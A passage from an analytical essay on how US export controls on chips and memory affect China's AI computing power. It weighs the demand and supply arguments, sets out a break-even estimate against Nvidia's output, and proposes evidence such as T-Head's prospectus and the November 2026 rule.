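Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as a single policy. Limits on finished chips increase demand for Chinese substitutes, while limits on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory reduce their supply. Huang's argument is mainly about demand, and Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI write mostly about supply, so they can all be right.

The cluster is consistent with export controls both helping and limiting Chinese chipmakers. T-Head found a large customer for a chip that might have struggled against unrestricted competition from Nvidia, but it can't make as many of its best chips as Alibaba and its customers want.

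If this account is right, unlimited imports of H200s could take some customers away from T-Head, but unlimited imports of memory would let it make more chips. Beijing's recent choices fit this pattern, since it blocked the H200 while asking Washington to relax the limits on memory.

### China without the controls

Judging the controls' overall effect requires comparing the computing power China has with what it would have had without them. The Shaoguan cluster is a small part of China's computing power, and it does not show how much China would have had without the controls. In that case, China Telecom might have built a larger cluster with Nvidia's chips, the same cluster with Zhenwu chips, or nothing in Shaoguan.

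Huawei's output in 2026 equals just under 4% of Nvidia's. So, roughly, if China could have bought more than 4% of Nvidia's chips without the controls, it would have gained more new computing power than it did with them, even if Huawei had made nothing. Including other Chinese designers might raise the break-even share to 8%. At its former 20% share of Nvidia's sales, China would get the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s a year.

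This calculation suggests that the controls have reduced China's computing power so far, but it is far from exact. It omits smuggled and rented chips, which raise the break-even share. It also assumes that Chinese designers would have sold nothing in an open market, which is too pessimistic. Finally, it attributes the whole effect to the US controls, though Beijing might have limited purchases from Nvidia anyway.

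Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough memory, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. Those would equal about four million H100s, over four times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output. But the estimate assumes that the limits on memory are lifted while those on Nvidia's chips remain. With no controls at all, Huawei would have more memory but would also lose customers to Nvidia.

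Even if Huang's argument is wrong about 2026, it could be right about the 2030s if sales in the protected market pay for a much stronger Chinese industry. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Huawei's individual chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, so the market would have to stay protected for a long time to produce an equal competitor.

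### Evidence that would help

T-Head's prospectus could show whether the controls changed its plans. A sharp rise in its research spending and customer orders after October 2022, or after the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025, would support the view that the controls sped up the replacement of American chips with Chinese ones. Steady growth from 2018 would suggest that Alibaba was going to build these chips anyway.

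If Beijing let Alibaba and the other licensed Chinese buyers import the H200, their purchases would better show whether domestic chips can compete with Nvidia's. If they kept ordering Zhenwu and Ascend chips for work that an H200 could do, the domestic chips would have become competitive without protection. A rush to buy H200s would mean that demand for domestic chips still depended on it.

The November 2026 rule provides another test, because its February deadline is the same for every affected data centre. SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled after the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reported. Researchers could compare the pace of releases before and after the deadline for developers that relied heavily on overseas chips and those that used mostly domestic ones. If only the first group's releases slowed, lost access to chips would be the likely cause,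 since the barriers to distillation affect both groups. Any rise in orders for Zhenwu chips over the same months would show how much of the lost computing Chinese suppliers could replace.
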